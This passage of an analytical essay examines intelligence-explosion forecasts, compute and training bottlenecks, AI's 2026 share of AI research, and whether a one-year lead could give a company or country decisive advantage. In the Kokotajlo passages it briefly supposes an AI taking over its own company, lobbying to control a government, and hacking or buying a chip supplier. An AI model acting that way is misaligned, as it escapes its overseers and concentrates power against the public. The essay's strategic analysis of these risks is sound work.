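| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The speedup is far less than the 900-fold increase in thinking because researchers also need computing power and can't divide every problem among themselves. A simple formula that accounts for both limits gives a factor of 15. Five AI researchers in a survey gave estimates that work out to 10 when they considered the whole speedup at once, and 28 when they considered its sources separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious.

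They estimated the room for improvement by comparing AI with the human brain. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 operations, and they assumed that training the first AI able to automate research would take 10^28. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a gain of four factors of ten, give or take two. They added another four to ten factors of ten for advantages that AI could have over the brain, such as far more training data, chosen better. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each factor of ten equals about one year of progress at the recent pace. In every simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

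The results were:

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

About three years passed between GPT-2, which mostly produced incoherent text, and the first ChatGPT. If an AI that already matched top researchers improved by the same amount, it would probably become far better than people in many fields.

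The feedback loop contributes less to the one-year results than one might expect. Davidson and Houlden use a value of about 0.3 for a, so with r at 1.2 each doubling takes 97 percent as long as the last. They also attribute only half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. If software progress simply kept its initial speedup for a year, that speedup would have to be at least 6. They spread the speedup evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 32, so the chance of this is

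ln(32/6) / ln(32/2) ≈ 60%.

Ten years of progress would require a speedup of at least 20, which has a 17 percent chance. Both figures almost match the simulations, so the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly offset each other. The loop matters more for short bursts. A constant speedup would fit three years of progress into four months only 21 percent of the time, about half as often as in the simulations.

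The one-year figures therefore depend mainly on the estimate of the initial speedup, which comes from a small survey, a simple formula and Davidson and Houlden's caution. One objection is that the percentages are guesses because the inputs are, and the two largely agree. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, tell readers to trust at most one significant figure, and consider the room for improvement especially uncertain. They also assume smooth trends, so they probably underestimate both the chance of a dead end and the chance of a radically better method.

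Another weakness is that earlier AI may already have made the easy improvements. A second version of the model allows for this by starting from present AI and increasing its help over five years. In the model, this gradual start doesn't make fast progress later less likely. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed, at 59 percent, and the chance of fitting in ten years rose from 17 to 32 percent. This is because the second version starts with a higher r and more room for improvement, since nobody has used up the early gains yet.

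The skeptics Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a loop based on software alone would continue past a tenfold improvement, which is about one year of progress at the recent pace. The scenario in *AI 2027* is near the fast end of the range of forecasts, and Davidson and Houlden give about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion faster than that.

### Computing power for experiments

AI research needs chips as well as researchers, because researchers test ideas by training models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. A company with 100 times as many researchers but no more chips could give each of them only a hundredth of the computing power.

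How much this matters depends on whether thinking can substitute for experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume it partly can. In their formula, 100 times as much thinking gives ten times as much research effort, if nobody duplicates anyone else's work. If every discovery instead needed a fixed amount of computing, 100 times as much thinking would give no gain. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing to try to measure how well one substitutes for the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

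Eth and Davidson think researchers could find ways around the limit on computing power. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. With plenty of time to work on each experiment, AI systems could catch mistakes before it starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Davidson and Houlden add that software has improved even though companies have not been able to run more experiments at the scale of their largest models, which have grown along with computing power.

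Some algorithms only help large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at a small scale. If hardware stopped growing, companies might not have enough computing power to benefit from new algorithms of this kind. But this pattern may exist because companies expected to have more chips and looked for algorithms that would make good use of them. With fixed hardware they would look for different algorithms, and nobody knows how many they would find.

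### The time it takes to train a model

Training a leading model can take months, which limits how often AI can build its successor. Eth and Davidson argue that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a run can take a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Davidson and Houlden added training time to their simulations, and the results barely changed.

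Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives the delay more weight. Equations like the one for S treat improvement as continuous, but real AI improves in rounds that each take time. A finite number of rounds can't produce infinite growth, however large the gain in each, so growth can become infinite only if the rounds shrink quickly toward zero length. Ord considers this very unlikely.

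This makes the extreme mathematical outcome less likely but still allows dangerous speeds. Suppose each round doubles the quality of the software, and the rounds take eight months, then four, two and one, after which they can't get any shorter. Growth is faster than exponential until the rounds reach one month, then exponential. At 12 doublings a year, software becomes about 4,000 times as good every year until it nears its limits.

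Ord also argues that measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth is heading toward infinity. For example, a monthly growth rate that rises from 10 percent to 20 and then 30 can keep rising in the same pattern forever without growth ever reaching infinity. By the same reasoning, an r above 1 today is only limited evidence about what happens later. Ord wants companies to report how long each round of improvement takes, since this determines how far the process can accelerate.

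### Ideas that get harder to find

The exponent b already allows for ideas getting harder to find, but it might increase. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think AI has picked only the low-hanging fruit so far. If AI makes the easy improvements quickly and then stalls, progress will come in a short spurt.

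A spurt can also end because AI improves only one part of a process. Suppose training has two stages that each cost 50 million dollars, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total cost falls only by about half, from 100 million to 50.5 million. Further progress on that stage can save at most another 500,000 dollars, so the total can't fall much more until somebody improves the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely, because AI improves fastest where it can easily check its own results. For example, it can easily check whether a change makes existing code run faster, but not whether a new design for the whole model is better.

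Eth and Davidson expect returns to fall eventually, but they see no reason for the limit to be just above human ability, since people were only the first animals clever enough to do science. Computer hardware also improved for decades even as ideas got harder to find. Davidson has estimated an r of about 7 for hardware in the long run and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though he thinks both might be too high. These figures show that strong returns can last a long time in a related field, but hardware researchers had growing budgets and new factories throughout.

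### Tasks that AI still can't do

In August 2026, people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. If AI can't take over these tasks, they limit how fast the rest of the research can go. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists treating AI research as just programming as one of the common forecasting mistakes.

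People could give more attention than they do now to the tasks AI can't do. This would help, but if people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the gain is at most tenfold, as the table at the start of this section shows.

AI might also become very good at AI research but remain mediocre at most other things. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful elsewhere in the economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones, so it could speed up mathematics, programming and other easily checked work while AI improved slowly at jobs that depend on judgment or on data nobody has collected. Such a takeoff would be fast by an index of research ability but slow by almost any measure of daily life. The split might not last, because a narrow system could discover a method that lets AI learn any job from a few examples.

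### If software alone is not enough

Holding hardware fixed is useful for studying the software loop, but companies keep buying chips. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Better AI can speed up this growth by designing better chips, and eventually by building and running the factories that make them.

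Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three separate feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop is the fastest because its only delay is the time needed to train new models. Designing chips takes longer, and building factories takes longest. If software improvements can't sustain an acceleration alone, adding better chip technology might be enough. If it isn't, AI would have to automate chip production too.

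In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the loops add up, and progress accelerates when the total exceeds 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.6 is too weak to accelerate progress alone. But if better AI also brings in money for more chips and data, and this adds 0.5, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

This is the basis of the slow view that Cotra describes. On this view, progress accelerates only as fast as new factories can be built, and outsiders can watch the construction. It also depends on more people agreeing to it. In the United States, local opposition stopped at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Capital could also run short if the economy grows too slowly to pay for ever larger investments. Which view is right affects competition as well as timing. A company that can improve its software in secret for months could leave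 its rivals far behind, whereas one that needs new factories has to buy from suppliers that also serve those rivals.

### AI's share of AI research in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to having agents edit whole files. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's products and systems, and the number of lines added per engineer per day had risen about eightfold since 2024. Claude's judgment has also improved. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64 percent of comparisons, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

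Progress has not sped up as much as code output. Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code as before, but its staff estimated that they were only four times as productive. METR's November review found that the company's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. These figures cover different periods, and the fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate. Still, one would expect the gains to shrink at each step if experiments, training time and human decisions held research back.

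In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. This share is much closer to what the feedback loop requires than a count of lines of code, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model might overrate work done by a similar model. Even if Claude did that 26 percent instantly and without supervision, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI, which fits METR's figure.

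Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop can sustain itself yet. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which making algorithms ten times as efficient adds about 15 points. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. A tenfold gain in efficiency then requires ten times the research effort. The loop sustains itself only if the 15 points gained supply that effort, so each point has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent (ln 10 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.15).

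The actual gain appears to have been smaller than 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. Even if the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is accurate, it comes to only 9 percent per point. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made researchers nearly 12 times as productive.

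I would not put much weight on the exact threshold. If the entire fourfold gain came during the last 8 of those 16 points, it was worth about 17 percent per point, which is above the threshold of 15. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that counts all stages of training and puts the improvement at tenfold a year. That would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7 percent. A fourfold gain spread over all 16 points exceeds that, but a twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, comes to 4 percent per point and still falls short.

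Research inputs may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing that went to AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless algorithmic progress has sped up to match, r is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher. The evidence suggests that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but the margin is smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. A note for METR (2026) by two of the paper's authors says that the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

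Forecasts differ accordingly. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predictions, gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that AI could build its own successor without people by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more (Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*). Clark also co-wrote a September paper with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) reports that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The 2028 dates concern when AI can do the research, which is separate from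 whether r is above 1, because AI could build its own successor in 2028 and still take longer to build each one after that.

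## What a one-year lead is worth at different stages

A company has a one-year lead if its closest rival needs a year to reach the level the company has today. How much better the company's AI is than the rival's depends on how much AI improves in that year. If capability doubles every d years, a one-year lead gives the leader 2^(1/d) times the follower's capability:

| Doubling time | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
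|---|---|
| 23 years | 1.03 times |
| 4 years | 1.19 times |
| 1 year | 2 times |
| 3 months | 16 times |

World output doubles in about 23 years at its present growth rate. Christiano's test uses doublings that take four years and one year. If one economy is a year ahead of an otherwise identical one, it is 3 percent richer at today's growth rate, but it would be twice as rich during a one-year doubling.

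The ratio stays constant as long as the doubling time does. Under superexponential growth it keeps rising, even if the lead in time stays at one year. Suppose capability is proportional to 1/s, where s is the number of years until growth would become infinite. The leader is a year further along the same curve and has s − 1 years left, so its capability is s/(s − 1) times the follower's:

| Years the follower has left | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
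|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 times |
| 5 | 1.25 times |
| 2 | 2 times |
| 1.1 | 11 times |

No real process reaches infinity, so these figures only illustrate how a lead can matter more without getting longer. The ratios also don't measure power directly. An AI with 16 times as much effective compute isn't 16 times as good at any particular task, but a slight advantage could be enough if it makes the difference between failing and succeeding at breaking into a rival's computers.

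### Christiano's twelve months and Kokotajlo's thirty years

Bostrom describes a decisive strategic advantage as enough for "complete world domination", but an actor that has one might be too cautious or too ethical to try.

Christiano thinks that being 12 months ahead when AGI arrives could be decisive, but that getting so far ahead would be as hard as having airplanes 30 years before anyone else. The comparison makes sense if technology is by then advancing about 30 times as fast as it used to. A country with the world's only airplanes from 1903 to 1933 would have been very hard to defeat, but people in other countries were flying within a few years of the Wright brothers.

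In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's forecast that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but still gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project could take over the world if it chose to.

Kokotajlo argued from military history. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910, on a scale like chess ratings, where a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90 percent of the time. He also noted that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He concluded that a 30-year lead would have been decisive at several points in the industrial era. If everything moves 10 times as fast, the equivalent lead is 3 years, and at 100 times the speed it is less than four months.

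These examples are good evidence that new weapons beat old ones in battle, but weaker evidence that one country could occupy and govern the rest of the world, which also takes people and supplies. Kokotajlo says he is no historian and calls the essay one argument among many.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer the usual objection that no project can get years ahead unless it invents more than the rest of the world combined. In the model, every project can use all public ideas, plus the ones it has discovered and kept secret. The project with the most secret ideas is therefore the most advanced, even if the others together discover far more.

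Kokotajlo thought a company could keep secrets long enough for its lead to matter. He argued that faster research wouldn't make leaks and spying 10 to 100 times as fast, because companies would still consist of people. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but needed four more years to build its own bomb. Companies also wouldn't have to sell their discoveries to survive, since investors were already covering losses of around a billion dollars a year at DeepMind. He thought one AI project would leak much less than a whole economy, such as Britain's, which failed to keep its early industrial technology at home.

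In his scenario, a one-year lead narrows to six months halfway through takeoff. He compares those six months to 15 to 150 years of the industrial era. But at the speeds he assumes, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years he considers decisive.

### Why a lead can shrink as everyone speeds up

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). Leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common in technology today, and he had assumed that a project could enter takeoff with one and keep it. He had confused the number of secret ideas a project has with the time its rivals need to catch up.

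He illustrates the difference with two identical cars that accelerate one after the other on a highway ramp. The distance between them grows, but if one car entered the ramp three seconds before the other, it is still three seconds ahead at full speed. Similarly, if AI projects shared nothing and relied only on their own discoveries, the lead in time would stay constant while the ratio between them grew, as in the tables above.

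Now suppose that 90 percent of the front car's acceleration comes from a wind, representing public discoveries, that pushes both cars equally. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot because the car behind covers that distance in much less time.

For example, if a leader has 100 secret ideas and its follower gains 100 ideas a year, the leader is a year ahead. If everyone then moves ten times as fast, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 100 ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead.

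How quickly the leader can rebuild its lead depends on what share of its new ideas it discovers itself. Suppose it now gains 1,000 ideas a year and discovers 10 percent of them itself, while the follower gets only the 900 public ones. The leader's stock of secrets grows by 100 a year, so it takes eight years to go from 100 to 900, a year of the follower's progress. If the leader discovers 30 percent itself, its stock grows by 300 a year and the follower gains 700, so the leader regains a one-year lead in only two years. Both figures favor the leader because they assume that the follower discovers nothing.

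With this correction, Kokotajlo wrote that keeping a three-year lead throughout a takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century, which is close to Christiano's comparison with airplanes. Kokotajlo told a reader that the essay's core argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, at least for a takeoff spread over many projects.

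The same reader asked whether a decisive advantage might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo conceded that it might, but the original argument would still fail, because one year's worth of secrets at the old pace is only a thirtieth of the lead he thought necessary.

He still thinks one company could gain a decisive advantage, and that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. The software feedback loop makes such a concentration more plausible, because a company whose own AI does nearly all of its research depends much less on what others publish.

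Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He was more doubtful about smaller actors such as companies. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it, probably after the company's own AI had taken over the company.

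### How far ahead developers are in 2026

Current leads are much shorter than a year. In 2026, open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's data. The median stay at the top of Epoch's capabilities index is about seven weeks.

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, which lets us convert these times into ratios of effective compute. The table also shows two cases in which progress becomes ten times as fast. In the first, the leader keeps the same lead in time, while in the second it keeps only the same ratio, because everyone benefits equally from the faster progress.

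| Lead today | Ratio today | Ratio at ten times the pace, if the lead in time stays the same | Lead at ten times the pace, if the ratio stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | About 2,200 | 12 days |
| 7 weeks | 1.4 | 22 | 5 days |

A lead of a few months could thus become either enormous or negligible, depending on whether rivals share in the acceleration.

Public records can also miss part of a lead. For example, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks, almost as long as a typical stay at the top of Epoch's index. If a company holds back its best systems for longer, its real lead could grow while its public lead stays the same.

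METR estimates Anthropic's recent speedup at 1.9 times. A company that progressed 1.9 times as fast as its rivals would gain almost eleven months of progress on them every year, but rivals also use AI in their research.

### Whether rivals can copy the leader

Parker Whitfill, who worked on the attempt to measure how well thinking can replace computing power in AI research, doubts that automating its research guarantees a company will stay ahead. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A rival could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill asks how OpenAI could prevent this, either legally or technically.

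One answer is to keep the best model inside the company and sell weaker or more specialized ones. A company could also limit how much customers use its best model, since AI research takes a great deal of computation. Companies already face a mild version of this problem. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on output from OpenAI's models, and it hides those models' full reasoning from customers to make such copying harder.

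Secrecy costs the company revenue it needs to buy chips, and doesn't protect against theft. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would give a rival the finished system at once. The rival would still need enough chips to run many copies, and it wouldn't necessarily learn how to build the next version.

Kokotajlo and Davidson have debated how quickly rivals could copy the leader's products during an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo argued that human engineers would need about as long as they do today to reverse-engineer a new product, and that if the leader were moving at 100 times the normal speed, the product would be obsolete by then. He also expects less spying, since AI systems would hold the important secrets instead of thousands of employees.

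Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as much as invention, and that a copier starts with clues. Even OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, which included a graph showing that performance rose as the model did more computation, made it easier for others to build similar systems. Davidson had been imagining a follower with AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo had been thinking of people without such AI.

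A follower six months behind would fall somewhere between these cases. Kokotajlo pointed out that when the leading project in *AI 2027* is making algorithmic progress at 100 times the normal speed, a project six months behind doesn't yet have AI that matches the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that six months of such an explosion would multiply effective compute by a million. He guessed that this might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He agreed that copying could then be too slow to help the follower, unless competition between companies in the leading country let foreigners use that country's best AI.

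He added that followers could catch up in software once the explosion ran out of easy improvements. A leader with only better software would then have limited time to use it to gain a more lasting advantage, such as chips, factories or control of territory. Kokotajlo expects the growth of robots and factories to overlap with the software explosion, which would leave followers less time to catch up.

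### Computing power and factories

A rival can make up for worse software with more chips. If software accounts for half of the recent tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, it improves by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, each year. A rival a year behind in software but with four times as many chips would then have more effective compute. If software improved three times as fast, a one-year software lead would multiply effective compute by about 32, and few rivals could buy enough chips to match that.

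Kokotajlo argued that even a small country such as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world if it were six months ahead in an intelligence explosion and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But he conceded that if Israel had 5 percent of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, the United States would probably catch up quickly. To keep the example, he had to stipulate that the United States would need another six months to reach superintelligence.

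Suppliers can weaken a lead too. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson thinks ASML could demand a large share of the profits from working with the leading AI company, or wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent AI could hack ASML, buy it, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to sell to someone else. Davidson agreed that this might happen, but he expects existing companies to keep more bargaining power than Kokotajlo expects them to.

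### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, by producing nearly everything. Davidson explores this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If all economies grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But after AGI, a country could use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so larger economies might grow faster than smaller ones.

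In Davidson's simplest version, each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. This produces the 1/s curve from the start of this section, with larger economies further along it. Suppose one country produces 60 percent of world output, and the other countries trade only with one another. By the time the others' combined output has tripled, the leader's has grown almost 200-fold and makes up 99 percent of world output.

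Davidson adds that because trading partners grow as one economy, the leader has to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, so the rest of the world could trade without it and outgrow it. But AI might raise the American share. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have 73 percent of world output, close to the 70 percent that Davidson suggests.

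No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines that it might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubles every year needs 19 months to recover, but one that doubles every month needs only seven weeks. A government might accept a few weeks of lower output in exchange for lasting dominance, or threaten to cut off trade to get better terms.

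He finds the spread of technology a stronger objection. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. An American company could earn a lot by having its AI show German workers how to build robots in existing German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation of robots, also in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales.

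Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the others only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks this might happen if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies, who already produce more than half of world output, tried to leave authoritarian countries behind. Export controls on AI chips are an early step toward such an effort.

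A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that produced 90 percent of world output and claimed 90 percent of the solar system could keep its share even after other countries had copied all its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim more than 60 percent of the solar system.

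Davidson also considers a single company that has a monopoly on the best AI, a trillion dollars of physical capital, and nine months before a rival catches up. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the 400 trillion dollars held by the rest of the world, since nine doublings turn 1 trillion into 512 trillion. With a doubling time of one year, which Davidson had estimated for the period right after AGI, it would reach only 1.7 trillion. He later decided that a software intelligence explosion would make faster growth more plausible, but he still thinks the company would be unlikely to overtake the rest of the world.

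### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), published by the research organization RAND, puts several of these forces into one model. Tobias Sytsma tracks four gaps between a leading bloc and a following one: the quality of their technology (x), how widely they use AI (z), their hardware (h) and their income (y). The gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. They change every year as follows:

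change in x = φ + λx·x + β·z

change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h)

change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The term with τ applies only when z is greater than h, meaning the leader's hardware advantage is too small to support its advantage in use. In that case, h also replaces z in the equation for x. If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap is y = x + z.

The symbols φ, ξ and ψ stand for a head start that fades after a set period. Each λ determines whether a gap closes or widens on its own. The other constants link the gaps: using AI improves it (β), better AI spreads further (ρ), and income pays for hardware (μ).

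The value of λx matters most. At −0.14, a technology gap halves about every five years, so a twofold advantage falls to 1.4-fold in that time. At 0.5, the gap doubles every 1.4 years. The gap is the logarithm of the technology ratio, so each doubling of the gap squares the ratio. A twofold advantage therefore becomes 4-fold, 16-fold and then 256-fold in a little over four years.

If hardware is plentiful, the leader can also pull away with a negative λx, provided that β·ρ is greater than λx·λz. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, in which wider use improves the AI and better AI leads to wider use. He compares it with three other scenarios, all with the same six-month head start:

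| Scenario | λx | β | ρ | Result over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | The blocs return to parity |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | The leader stays ahead by a limited amount |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | The leader pulls far ahead |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | The leader pulls far ahead |

In the stable-gap scenario, λz is also −0.15, so λx·λz is only about 0.02, while β·ρ is 0.08. With unlimited hardware, the leader would pull away, but the hardware shortage keeps the gap small.

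Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations with random values from wide ranges. This table shows how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years:

| Length of head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Making the head start eight times as long raises the chance of a 100-fold gap by less than 20 percentage points. The gap eventually closes in 20 to 24 percent of simulations, however long the head start. A longer head start makes the gap larger, but the other constants determine whether it closes or widens.

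A 12-month head start here means that the leader has an outside advantage for 12 months, not that it is 12 months ahead. With φ in the middle of its range, this advantage alone makes the leader's technology about 65 percent better than the follower's by the end of the year.

The percentages also depend heavily on the ranges that Sytsma chose. A technology gap widens by itself when λx is positive, and he drew λx evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so this happens in about 62 percent of simulations. Those simulations produced 1,942 of the 2,024 cases with a 100-fold gap. The leader reached a 100-fold gap in about 78 percent of simulations with a positive λx, but in only about 5 percent of the rest. Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a gap widens by itself should expect a 100-fold gap about 20 percent of the time, compared with about half the time across all the simulations.

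The upper limit of 0.5 is also a guess. Sytsma based it on Eth and Davidson's work on the software loop, but he had to assume that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology in general, and that a quarter of the speedup stays with the leader instead of spreading.

Sytsma's shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years to reach the 100-fold gap when λx is positive and 14.5 years when it is negative, though the fastest cases take three years. The follower would have time to respond, but a response works much better when λx is negative. Sytsma tested policies that begin when the leader's income is five times the follower's. A strong package of restrictions on the leader's chips, research and investment prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases with a negative λx and about 12 percent of those with a positive one. A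 strong effort to limit the use of the leader's AI in other countries prevented the gap in 19 percent of the negative cases and 1 percent of the positive ones.

With a positive λx, the strong package prevents about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it begins early enough. But a follower that waits for its income to fall behind may start too late, because AI can affect research before it affects income.

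The model assumes that AI can replace human labor perfectly and always does what its owners want. It leaves out wars and third countries. It can show how an income gap might grow, but not how large a gap would let the leader control everyone else.

### Coalitions and force

Other countries could respond to a leader by working together. Kokotajlo expected this to be harder than a trade embargo, because he thought AI research depended mostly on a few talented people talking face to face. He also argued that a successful coalition would be just another project that could gain a decisive advantage.

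Partners in such a coalition would have reason to distrust one another. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only among themselves, they can outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the other 25, so people who foresee this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a common ideology or binding commitments could hold a group together, and that a single country could rely on its government to prevent a split.

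If AI does most of the research, a coalition trying to match the leader needs fewer talented people and more chips, which are easier to pool. Suppose the leader has a quarter of the world's AI chips and is a year ahead in software. If software improves by a factor of 3.2 a year, the leader has about as much effective compute as everyone else combined. If AI speeds this up so that three years of progress happen in one, the same one-year lead gives the leader about ten times as much effective compute as everyone else combined. A coalition that could match the leader at today's pace might therefore be far too weak once AI has sped up research.

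Countries that can't catch up might use force instead, for example by sabotaging the leader's data centers. Davidson sets this aside to focus on economics, and Kokotajlo, in his argument about Israel, assumes that nobody attacks. Other governments can respond to a lead only if they know about it, so a leader that hid a one-year lead for eleven months would leave them one month to negotiate, build or attack.
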